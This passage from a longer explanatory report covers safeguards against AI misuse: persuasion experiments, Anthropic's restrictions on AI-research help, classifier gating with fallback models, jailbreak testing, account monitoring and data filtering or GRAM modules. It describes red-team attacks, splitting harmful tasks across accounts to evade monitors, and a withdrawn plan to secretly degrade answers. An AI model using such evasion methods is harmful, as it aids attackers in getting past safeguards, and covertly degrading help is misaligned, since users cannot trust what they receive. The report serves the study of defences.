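
Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. One conversation in spring is therefore unlikely to decide an autumn election. A conversation the night before the vote might matter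 more, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

The participants were also paid to exchange messages with strangers, whereas a voter at home can stop after the first message and may trust a friend more than a chatbot. Even so, the experiments are strong evidence that current models can out-argue skilled people in text when the other person is willing to read the messages.

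### Withholding persuasion without withholding explanation

The models seem to have won mostly by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. That correlation doesn't prove that people were persuaded by the claims, but it fits the result of limiting the AI's length and speed.

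This makes it very difficult to withhold persuasion alone. Someone who wants the evidence on a proposed sugar tax needs the same facts as a campaigner who wants to promote it. A developer could make its model's answers on political subjects shorter and slower, but participants who talked to the slowed AI also rated their learning about 12 points lower out of 100, nearly twice the drop in their ratings for enjoyment.

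Requiring the model to be accurate would be worthwhile, but the model would still be persuasive. True and false claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate. A model limited to true claims could still choose the ones that favour its side.

A developer has a better chance of restricting the deception around a campaign, such as networks of fake accounts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, describes a test of such deception. Anthropic asked a version with reduced safety training to run two campaigns on simulated social networks, one to depress turnout for a candidate and one to inflame divisions between groups. The model's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 and 23.5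 for Mythos 5.

Anthropic has a threshold for models that can run deceptive influence operations from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight. It tested a Claude model on two tasks and called the result inconclusive, because other copies of Claude played the targets and the scores were close to the maximum the test could measure. With its normal safety training, the model refused both tasks. But each task had an openly harmful purpose, and a real propagandist could ask for one ordinary-looking post at a time.

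For ordinary political argument, Anthropic tries to make the model help both sides equally. It tests this with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, and Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent for even-handedness while refusing 2.1 per cent of prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues give a good reason for equal treatment, which is that a company gains influence by deciding which positions its model will argue for, even if every user has the same access. A broad ban on persuasion would require many more such decisions, since someone would have to decide which explanations counted as political.

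### Withholding help with AI research

A public model can help people build other powerful models. It can assist with the engineering, or a rival can train another model on large numbers of its answers, which is called distillation. Either way, the new model may have much of the original's ability but none of its safeguards, so a developer that leaves both routes open could weaken its own restrictions on cyber and biology.

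Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with restrictions on AI development. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, but doesn't list AI development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes that restriction, with examples such as building pretraining software, running training across many machines and designing AI chips. According to the card, the restriction should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

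Anthropic originally planned to apply this restriction without telling users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reproduces the first version of the text, under which Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make its help less effective by methods such as altering the user's prompt. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, an estimate that thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also quotes. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the plan "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

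The critics were right to object to the secrecy, because a researcher who unknowingly gets worse help may conclude that a good idea doesn't work, whereas one who sees a refusal can use another model. The day after the launch, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible and send flagged requests to an older model, as it already did in other fields.

Anthropic has kept the restriction, and it also checks requests to its newer Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models for frontier AI development and distillation. In September 2026, Anthropic said these two categories and biology had its lowest rates of mistaken flags. It charges for requests blocked in these categories even when the model has not begun to answer, so users also pay for requests blocked by mistake.

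### Telling the safety reason from the commercial one

Anthropic gives a safety reason for restricting the use of Claude for AI research, which is that Claude could speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but who may not have comparable safeguards. It also gives a commercial reason, which is that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic argues that classifiers are needed as well, because the terms alone would hold back only the developers who obey them.

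Lambert calls the hidden version of the restriction a market entrenchment tactic. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, objects to the visible version too. It compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write programs that compete with Microsoft's own.

Safety and business reasons would lead to different rules. If only safety mattered, Anthropic could vet a competitor with strong safeguards and grant it an exception, but would refuse a careless laboratory even if it posed no commercial threat. Anthropic would also need to limit its own use of the model, since it says it is worried about the overall pace of AI development. If only business mattered, Anthropic would refuse every competitor and let its own staff use the model freely.

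Anthropic's rule is somewhere between these. It is fairly narrow, which fits the safety reason. But the access programmes announced at launch covered only cybersecurity and biology, so a careful competitor had no obvious way to apply. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5 in its own research.

The safety case for restricting access to AI research capabilities depends on how much a model speeds that research up. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff, and found no sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress due to AI. This weakens the case for restriction, but a much smaller speed-up could still matter if it went to a laboratory with poor safeguards. Anthropic says it is uncertain how severe the risk is.

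Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested the reverse arrangement in a post that Fortune quotes. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. Howard claimed that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, which is wrong because a competitor could use the model to build a better one. His proposal would also help careless developers catch up. But it addresses a real problem with Anthropic's rule, which gives the leading company sole use of its best research assistant.

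Restricting distillation is easier to justify than restricting AI research, because few people need to copy a model to do their work, and a copy could bypass every other safeguard. A restriction on AI research should be narrow and visible, with exceptions for developers who can show that their safeguards are adequate.

### Refusing the harmful objective

A sensible rule for strategy and persuasion is to refuse harmful objectives and leave the rest of the field open. Suppose a waste contractor wants the city council to renew its contract. A model can draft its case, predict the council's objections and suggest concessions. It should refuse to write fake letters from residents or to find a councillor's debts so the contractor can threaten him. If the contractor asks for all of this at once, the model can do the legitimate part and refuse the rest.

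Anthropic's tests on elections show that models can already follow such a rule fairly well. In tests of single requests, Mythos 5.1 handled 99.67 per cent of 300 harmful prompts safely and refused none of 300 harmless ones. In longer conversations with users trying to get around the rule, 90 per cent of its responses were appropriate. One user asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about where to vote. The model helped with the scene but wouldn't write the caller's script, which would also have worked on real voters.

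It did worse when a user repeatedly asked for a list of supporters with invented identities. It never wrote the list, but its refusals described how someone could put one together. Elections are also a relatively easy case, because giving out a false polling location is clearly harmful whoever asks for it.

The rule fails when users hide their objective, as it did with the cloud-storage requests. Judging strategy requests by their content instead rarely helps, because a coup plotter's list of undecided legislators looks the same as a lobbyist's. A plotter can also divide the work among several accounts so no single conversation reveals the plan.

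People will also disagree about which objectives are harmful. Some would want a model to help officers plan a coup to remove a dictator and restore elections. Whether or not the developer allows this, it is taking a side in another country's politics.

An executive coup is the hardest case, because most of its steps may be legal. A president can appoint loyal judges, change a committee's rules and move an election date, and may believe that each step is good for the country. A developer that refused to help with any of these would be refusing to help with ordinary government. The judges, legislators, journalists and voters who can stop such a president would need good strategic advice too.

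## Blocking hazardous requests while the model runs

Once a developer has decided what its model should withhold, it has to apply that decision to every request while the user waits. Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented attempt. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, the version for vetted users, so the two differ in the checks that Anthropic runs alongside the model. Anthropic has published detailed figures for these checks, but outsiders have confirmed only some of them.

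### What happens to a request

The first check is the model itself, which developers train to decline dangerous requests. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without added safeguards on prompts from 16 areas of its usage policy, in seven languages. The model gave no harmful help on 97.09 per cent of the harmful prompts and refused only 0.03 per cent of the harmless ones, so this training rarely hinders honest users. A jailbreak can raise the share of harmful prompts that get help.

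For cybersecurity, Fable 5 adds a two-stage check. A small program called a probe screens all traffic for signs of hacking by examining the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a language-model classifier, and the service uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation.

Anthropic trained the cyber classifier on examples of harmful exchanges, then added attacks that its own automated testers had generated. It favoured examples of long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because such tasks make widespread abuse possible. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic builds the biology classifier's training examples from written rules about what to allow and what to block. To change what the classifier blocks, the company rewrites the rules and retrains it.

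In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to a weaker fallback model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. The API blocks a flagged request by default and returns a reason. The customer's software can then retry with the fallback model, or the customer can have Anthropic's servers do this automatically.

The checks can also interrupt a long job partway through. In one test, Anthropic gave the model known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and asked it to build exploits. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model can do part of a hazardous job before the service stops it.

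### Choosing the fallback model

An attacker who triggers the gate may still get an answer from the fallback model, so the gate withholds only the difference in capability between the two models. Anthropic measured that difference by comparing Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, which has no cyber safeguards.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Building a working exploit for the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 8.8% |
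| Crashing open-source software without clues about where its flaws are | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The gap is tenfold for exploits and much smaller for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic blocked both kinds of request at launch, although judging by uplift, it had a strong reason to block requests for exploits and a weaker one to block searches for vulnerabilities.

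A fallback model also means that users lose less when the classifier flags a harmless request. Until Fable 5 came out, Opus 4.8 was the most capable model that Anthropic offered to everyone, so a biology student whose harmless question triggered the classifier still got a good answer from it. But the fallback has to be weak in the restricted field, and a suitable one gets harder to find as a developer's ordinary models improve. When Anthropic tested Fable 5's successor in September 2026, it sent flagged biology tasks to the newer Opus 5 but still sent flagged cyber tasks to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

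The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which began reaching users that month, has a comparable limit and refuses advanced cyber requests. A penetration tester whose request is refused gets no answer, whereas in Anthropic's apps she would get one from Opus 4.8. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because she can ask a weaker model herself, and so can an attacker. Neither limit affects a city official working on a waste contract.

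### Why almost every flag is a false alarm

Serious attackers are rare among a model's users, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags honest people. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000,000 sessions are hazardous, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 4 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag about 40,000 harmless sessions and 9 or 10 hazardous ones.

true flags = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

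false flags = 999,990 × 0.04 ≈ 40,000

share of flags that are true = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 40,000) ≈ 1 in 4,200

If the developer cuts the false-flag rate to 0.4 per cent, about 4,000 false flags remain and about one flag in 420 is true. Catching more of the hazardous sessions barely changes the share of flags that are true. At the original false-flag rate, a classifier that caught all ten hazardous sessions would still flag about 40,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 4,000 would be true.

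A flag is therefore a good enough reason to send a request to a weaker model, since a mistake does the user little harm, but a very poor reason to close someone's account or call the police. A developer might also check in two stages to reduce false flags and save compute. Suppose the probe flags 4 per cent of harmless sessions and the classifier then clears nine in ten of them. The final false-flag rate is 0.4 per cent, and the developer has run the classifier, which takes more compute than the probe, on only about 40,000 sessions instead of a million. However, the classifier may also clear a hazardous session that the probe had caught.

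The real figure for Fable 5 looks similar to the invented 4 per cent. Anthropic's launch announcement said that, in early data, fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a fallback. That figure includes fallbacks for exploit requests that Anthropic meant to block. It is also an average over all users. If one session in 25 came from a biologist and the service flagged exactly those sessions, the average would be 4 per cent even though the model would be useless to biologists.

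### What honest users lost

Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifier to block many harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. With this margin, a dangerous request should still be blocked even if the classifier slightly underestimates the danger. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

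In biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic says the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. Because Anthropic was willing to accept worse service for the biology student, the city official could use Fable 5 in June.

Outside testers found that the losses varied widely. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, collects their results from June 2026. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a set of ten tests, saw Fable 5 fall back on about 8 per cent of tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35 per cent. Vals AI, a testing company, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

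Vals AI also scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only slightly, from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent, which took the model from second place to 94th. These tests contain far more advanced science than most people's requests do, so they exaggerate the loss for an ordinary user, though they may be roughly accurate for a working scientist.

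The best measure of how much safeguards reduce coding performance comes from Fable 5.1, because Anthropic tested the same model under two sets of safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, the vetted version scored 60.9 per cent and the public version 55.8 per cent. The safeguards probably caused this gap of about five points, although some of the interrupted tasks may have been security work that Anthropic intended to block.

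Interruptions can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly for this reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Some of those customers may move to models with weaker safeguards.

### How the blocking changed from June to September

Fable 5's safeguards initially became stricter after researchers at Amazon found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report prompted a US government directive that led Anthropic to suspend the model until July. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

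This was a poor trade if Anthropic's account of the incident is right. Every model Anthropic tested, including its weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Programmers therefore lost some of Fable 5's help so that Anthropic could block something attackers could get elsewhere. Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

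In August, Anthropic loosened the biology classifier. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent, and it expected the biggest improvement on everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic does not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research. The student's question about how a virus assembles its shell may still be redirected too.

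Useful and dangerous work overlap in fields besides vaccine research. Anthropic also gives the example of the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

Users of the coding tool Claude Code could expect about 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in September. This is partly because Anthropic now lets the public model look for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, exploit building and scans of compiled programs still go to an Opus model. The June incident had begun less than three months before the release, with a report that Fable 5 could be made to find vulnerabilities.

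Anthropic gave both percentages without absolute rates, so readers can't tell from them how often the classifiers still fire. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, because it kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

### How hard the safeguards were to break

Anthropic's launch announcement reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all tasks in a field. But according to the system card, the 1,000 hours are an estimate based on about 100,000 attempts in a public contest, and the contestants attacked Opus 4.8 running with similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself. Anthropic also lists several other tests of the cyber safeguards.

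| Tester | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single harmful questions |
| AISI, continued | Fable 5 | About two more days | Some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable complete attack |
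| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |

AISI's result is the most informative, because its testers are experts and worked on the launch version. They needed only hours to get single answers, but could not reliably get the model through a whole attack in the time they had. AISI warned that these were interim findings and that the time it took is not a fair measure of the safeguards' strength. The contests are weaker evidence because contestants had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks.

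Anthropic also ran an automated attacker on short cyber tasks. The attacker completed 73 per cent of them with Opus 4.7, 57 per cent with Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent with Fable 5. That is a large improvement within a few releases, although Anthropic designed both the attacker and the defence.

The company expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it does not claim that they are unbreakable. It plans to update them quickly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. It is also drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily other people could find it. The Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion.

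### Harm that builds up over many requests

If experts can get single answers within hours, the risk depends largely on how much harm one answer can do. Large attacks usually take many steps, some of which look harmless on their own. A request to summarise how a company's staff log in could come from a new employee or from someone planning a break-in.

A model can sometimes recognise the pattern within one conversation. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the parts of a deceptive influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had produced. 10a Labs likewise found that the classifiers detected the pattern of an attack once enough pieces appeared together. Neither check helps much if the pieces are in separate conversations, so the developer also has to monitor each account's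 activity over time.

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, an essay written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, argues that this kind of monitoring can work even if every check is unreliable. It assumes that a small group without top experts would need hours of advice to build a biological weapon, which means hundreds or perhaps thousands of requests. The developer only has to catch one of these requests to ban the group and report it to the police.

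In the essay's example, an automated monitor picks out the most suspicious 0.1 per cent of requests for human experts to read. A skilled attacker evades it so well that it catches each harmful request with a probability of only 5 per cent. Over n requests, the chance of catching the attacker at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

| Harmful requests needed | Chance of catching the attacker |
|---|---|
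| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

The last row is the essay's own figure, and the others follow from the same formula. The rows show how much the argument depends on the number of requests. The author accepts that an AI might instead help by giving a few extremely good answers, in which case between 1 and 30 requests could be dangerous. The author considers this less likely but calls it a possible crux.

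The formula also treats each request as an independent chance of detection. An attacker who gets past the monitor once may be able to use the same method every time, which would make a hundred requests hardly riskier for the attacker than one. The essay proposes several different monitoring models, so that one trick is unlikely to fool them all, and bans to stop attackers from experimenting. Bans fail if a banned user can open another account, so the essay also recommends identity checks for access to advanced biology.

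With enough attackers, someone will escape detection by chance. If 200 groups each have a 0.6 per cent chance of escaping, about one probably will. The essay proposes basing the response on the number of cases, for example by shutting down biology access or spending much more on review once more than three FBI investigations are open.

Cybercrime needs a different standard. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so the main danger is that AI makes their work cheaper. By one estimate, keeping damage below $100 million might only require keeping criminal requests below about 100,000, so the monitor could miss far more of them. But a developer cannot easily put cyber skills behind a separate service with identity checks, because they are part of the general coding ability that everyone uses.

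A reader of the essay objected that the approach may not last. If a model becomes better than any human at designing toxic substances, a handful of its answers could be enough, and governments with large budgets would have a reason to attack its safeguards. The author agreed that this was worrying and hoped such tools would be specialised enough for a person to check every request.

Monitoring also affects honest users. At a false-flag rate of 0.1 per cent, a scientist who asks 1,000 biology questions would on average have one of them read by a stranger. That is tolerable if the reviewer understands the science and a mistake has no consequences, but it would be a serious problem if the flag led to an automatic ban.

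### Keeping records of conversations

A developer can look for patterns across conversations only if those conversations are stored. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that all prompts and answers, including those of business customers, be stored for 30 days. It said it would use this data only for safety purposes, such as detecting attacks spread over many requests and reducing false positives, and would log every time an employee viewed it.

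Some users refused these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on private reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the puzzles, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. A law firm or hospital could have stronger reasons to object, so a storage rule meant to catch attackers can keep them from using the model at all, even for the general advice that domain gating is supposed to leave open.

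Anthropic has since designed a system in which business customers keep the records on cloud infrastructure they control. Automated checks still look for misuse, but by default the customer does any human review. Anthropic planned to phase the system in from autumn 2026, and until then it lets eligible customers use the model without any stored records. The system should work well against a dishonest employee of the customer. It offers less protection if the customer itself is the attacker, because its own staff would review the evidence.

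## Training a model that lacks the hazardous skill

A classifier leaves the hazardous skill in the model, where a jailbreak may still elicit it. A developer can instead try to produce a model that lacks the skill by filtering the training data, applying unlearning, or using removable modules.

Filtering and unlearning give every user the same model, so a developer that wanted to let penetration testers use cyber skills would have to run a second model for them. Removable modules avoid this, because the developer can switch the cyber module on for the testers and off for the public.

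### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering of training data on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some models on ordinary text and others on text without documents about dual-use biology. Their filter kept any document containing fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious ones, about 92 per cent of the total. The strictest version removed the rest. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that would otherwise have been removed from the data for the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

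The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions about biological threats when the researchers presented each possible answer separately. Guessing raises scores on ordinary multiple-choice tests. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original version of this test. The researchers saw no overall loss of ability outside biology.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic, with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered a model's score on hazardous multiple-choice questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing:

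(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The model showed no significant loss in prose, code, maths or general science. But even the unfiltered model did not score far above chance, so this is weak evidence about models that are strong in the subject.

Filtering also depends on finding the hazardous text, which is difficult. Chen and colleagues added a second check by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been the best at sorting invented examples. Filtering with this check slightly raised the model's score on the hazardous questions, perhaps because real documents differed from the invented ones. The classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' study caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous, as Shilov, Cloud and colleagues point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025).

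A model can also learn from fragments inside harmless documents. GPT-2 picked up some French from occasional quotations in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens (words and parts of words) in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous field. If an article about indoor farming contains one sentence about food poisoning, a token filter can hide that sentence and keep the rest.

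With token filtering, the largest model tested (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but had no effect on more distant subjects. Its effect on medicine grew with model size.

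A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still try to answer questions about it. One of the filtered models called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. The developer therefore also has to train the model to decline, which may be easier after token filtering. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the best token-filtered model refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it didn't refuse other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

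Some developers already filter their training data. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are very secretive about this work. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how much of the largest models' training data was filtered.

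### Why unlearning wears off

Unlearning is meant to remove a hazardous skill from a model that has already been trained, which filtering can't do. One common method, RMU, trains the model further to scramble its internal activity on hazardous text while preserving that activity on other text. Circuit breaking works in a similar way. MaxEnt trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about what comes next in a hazardous passage.

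But these methods mostly suppress knowledge that remains in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reports a similar argument that safety fine-tuning often adds only a "wrapper" around abilities the model keeps.

Even harmless fine-tuning can undo the suppression. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of biological threats. A company that fine-tuned an unlearned model on its own documents could therefore restore a hazardous skill by accident.

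### How GRAM separates the fields

Shilov and colleagues tried to train a model so that specific knowledge could be removed later. They reserved a small part of the network for biology, let articles labelled as biology change only that part, and set its weights to zero after training. In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, this removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. The method also made training on general knowledge about 6 per cent slower.

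In July 2026, Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several fields that a developer can switch on and off independently. Their method is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. A gradient shows how each weight should change to improve the model's predictions, and gradient routing applies those changes only to chosen parts of the network.

GRAM starts from a Transformer, the usual design for a language model, which processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a block of artificial neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small module beside it for each restricted field. The output of this part of the layer is the sum of the core's output and the output of every active module:

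h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers that enters the block, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. If E₂ holds virology and E₃ holds cybersecurity, a penetration tester with a vetted exception gets E₁(h_in) + E₃(h_in), while the public gets E₁(h_in) alone.

During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts of the network process it and which parts learn from it. The main experiment used the following rules:

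| Label on the batch | Active parts | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, plus one random module in about a fifth of batches | All active parts |
| A restricted field, such as virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core in about half of batches |

The core includes the MLP blocks and the rest of the shared network. Because the core is active even for virology papers, the virology module doesn't have to learn English from them. Switching on a random module during some general batches trains the core to work well with or without active modules.

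Letting the core learn from half of the restricted batches improves general performance, but it also puts some of the restricted knowledge into a part of the network that the developer can't switch off.

The developer sets the switches for each user when it serves the model, so one training run can cover every combination of fields. A jailbreak can't switch a module on, because the service controls the switches, but it could still draw out anything hazardous that the core had learned.

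### Measuring how much the model has lost

Roland and colleagues measure removal by how well a model predicts the next token of text from a given field. They call the prediction error the loss. They compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. The compute ratio is the fraction of its training that the baseline needed to predict the text as well as the tested model does:

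compute ratio = baseline steps needed to match the tested model's loss ÷ baseline steps needed to reach its own final loss

In symbols,

CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) ÷ L⁻¹(ℓ(B, D))

where ℓ(M, D) is the loss of model M on text from field D, B is the baseline, and L⁻¹ converts a loss into the number of training steps the baseline needed to reach it.

Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps. If a model with its virology module switched off predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 12,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 12,000 ÷ 20,000, or 0.60. The ratio should be close to 1 for general text and permitted fields. For a withheld field, it is called the forget ratio and would ideally be 0.

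The researchers first tested GRAM on two million computer-written children's stories, making four of the 48 topics, such as alien encounters, removable. They compared GRAM with filtering, MaxEnt, and adapters, which are small add-ons that a developer trains after the core, each on one field.

| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
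| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM almost matched filtering on every measure. MaxEnt seemed to remove part of the knowledge, but a little fine-tuning restored nearly all of it.

None of the forget ratios is close to 0, so removal is only partial on this measure. Much of what remains is probably harmless. A story about aliens is mostly ordinary English, so a model trained on other stories can predict it fairly well even if it has never read about aliens. Similarly, a model can predict much of a virology paper from general science.

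A forget ratio doesn't show whether the missing knowledge includes the dangerous details. A model with a ratio of 0.60 might be useless to someone building a weapon, or it might have lost little more than some jargon. To find out, researchers would need to test the model on the hazardous tasks themselves.

The stories also show that a developer can get stronger removal by keeping restricted topics out of the core's training, but everyone then gets a slightly worse model. When the core never learned from restricted topics, the forget ratio was 0.69 and the ratio for general text was 0.90. When it always learned from them, the two ratios rose to 0.89 and 0.97.

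### The test on real scientific text

In the more realistic experiment, the researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four restricted fields. These were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module had 49 million parameters.

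With modules switched off, GRAM removed the withheld fields about as well as filtering did and performed nearly as well as the baseline on general text. Adapters gave similar results. As with the stories, a little fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's removal.

GRAM's main advantage over filtering is that it needs less computing. Filtering required five separate models to cover five combinations of fields, which took five times as much computing as the single GRAM run.

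GRAM also did better than adapters when a user needed several fields at once. Its performance in virology stayed the same with all four modules on, although it had never been trained in that configuration. Adapters generally performed worse when more than one was on.

A developer could also use the switches to update its rules. If open-weight models caught up in one field, the developer could switch on that field's module for everyone, whereas a filtered model would need more training. But the developer can't easily change what a module covers after training. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier about two months after launch, and a developer that had put too much biology into a module couldn't fix that as quickly.

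### Imperfect labels and larger models

GRAM uses labels to determine which module learns from each text, but no developer can label billions of documents perfectly. Roland and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on models with 400 million parameters, with only half of the training data labelled. Filtering and adapters treated all unlabelled text as general, while GRAM processed it with every module active and trained the whole network on it.

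With all the restricted fields removed, GRAM's forget ratio was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, but its general performance ratio was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 against 0.99. The forget ratio is probably lower because the virology module, once it has specialised on labelled papers, also absorbs most of the learning from unlabelled ones. The researchers have not tested this explanation directly.

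This is the strongest argument for modules over filtering. The benefit may be smaller in practice, though, because a real classifier's mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. If the classifier missed every hazardous text in one language, for example, the module might never learn to absorb them. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment is somewhat reassuring, since it used a real classifier and their method still removed biology more effectively than filtering did.

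Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more text for the larger models. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, forget ratios fell while general performance stayed high. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which they can get from any text, while larger models learn more field-specific knowledge.

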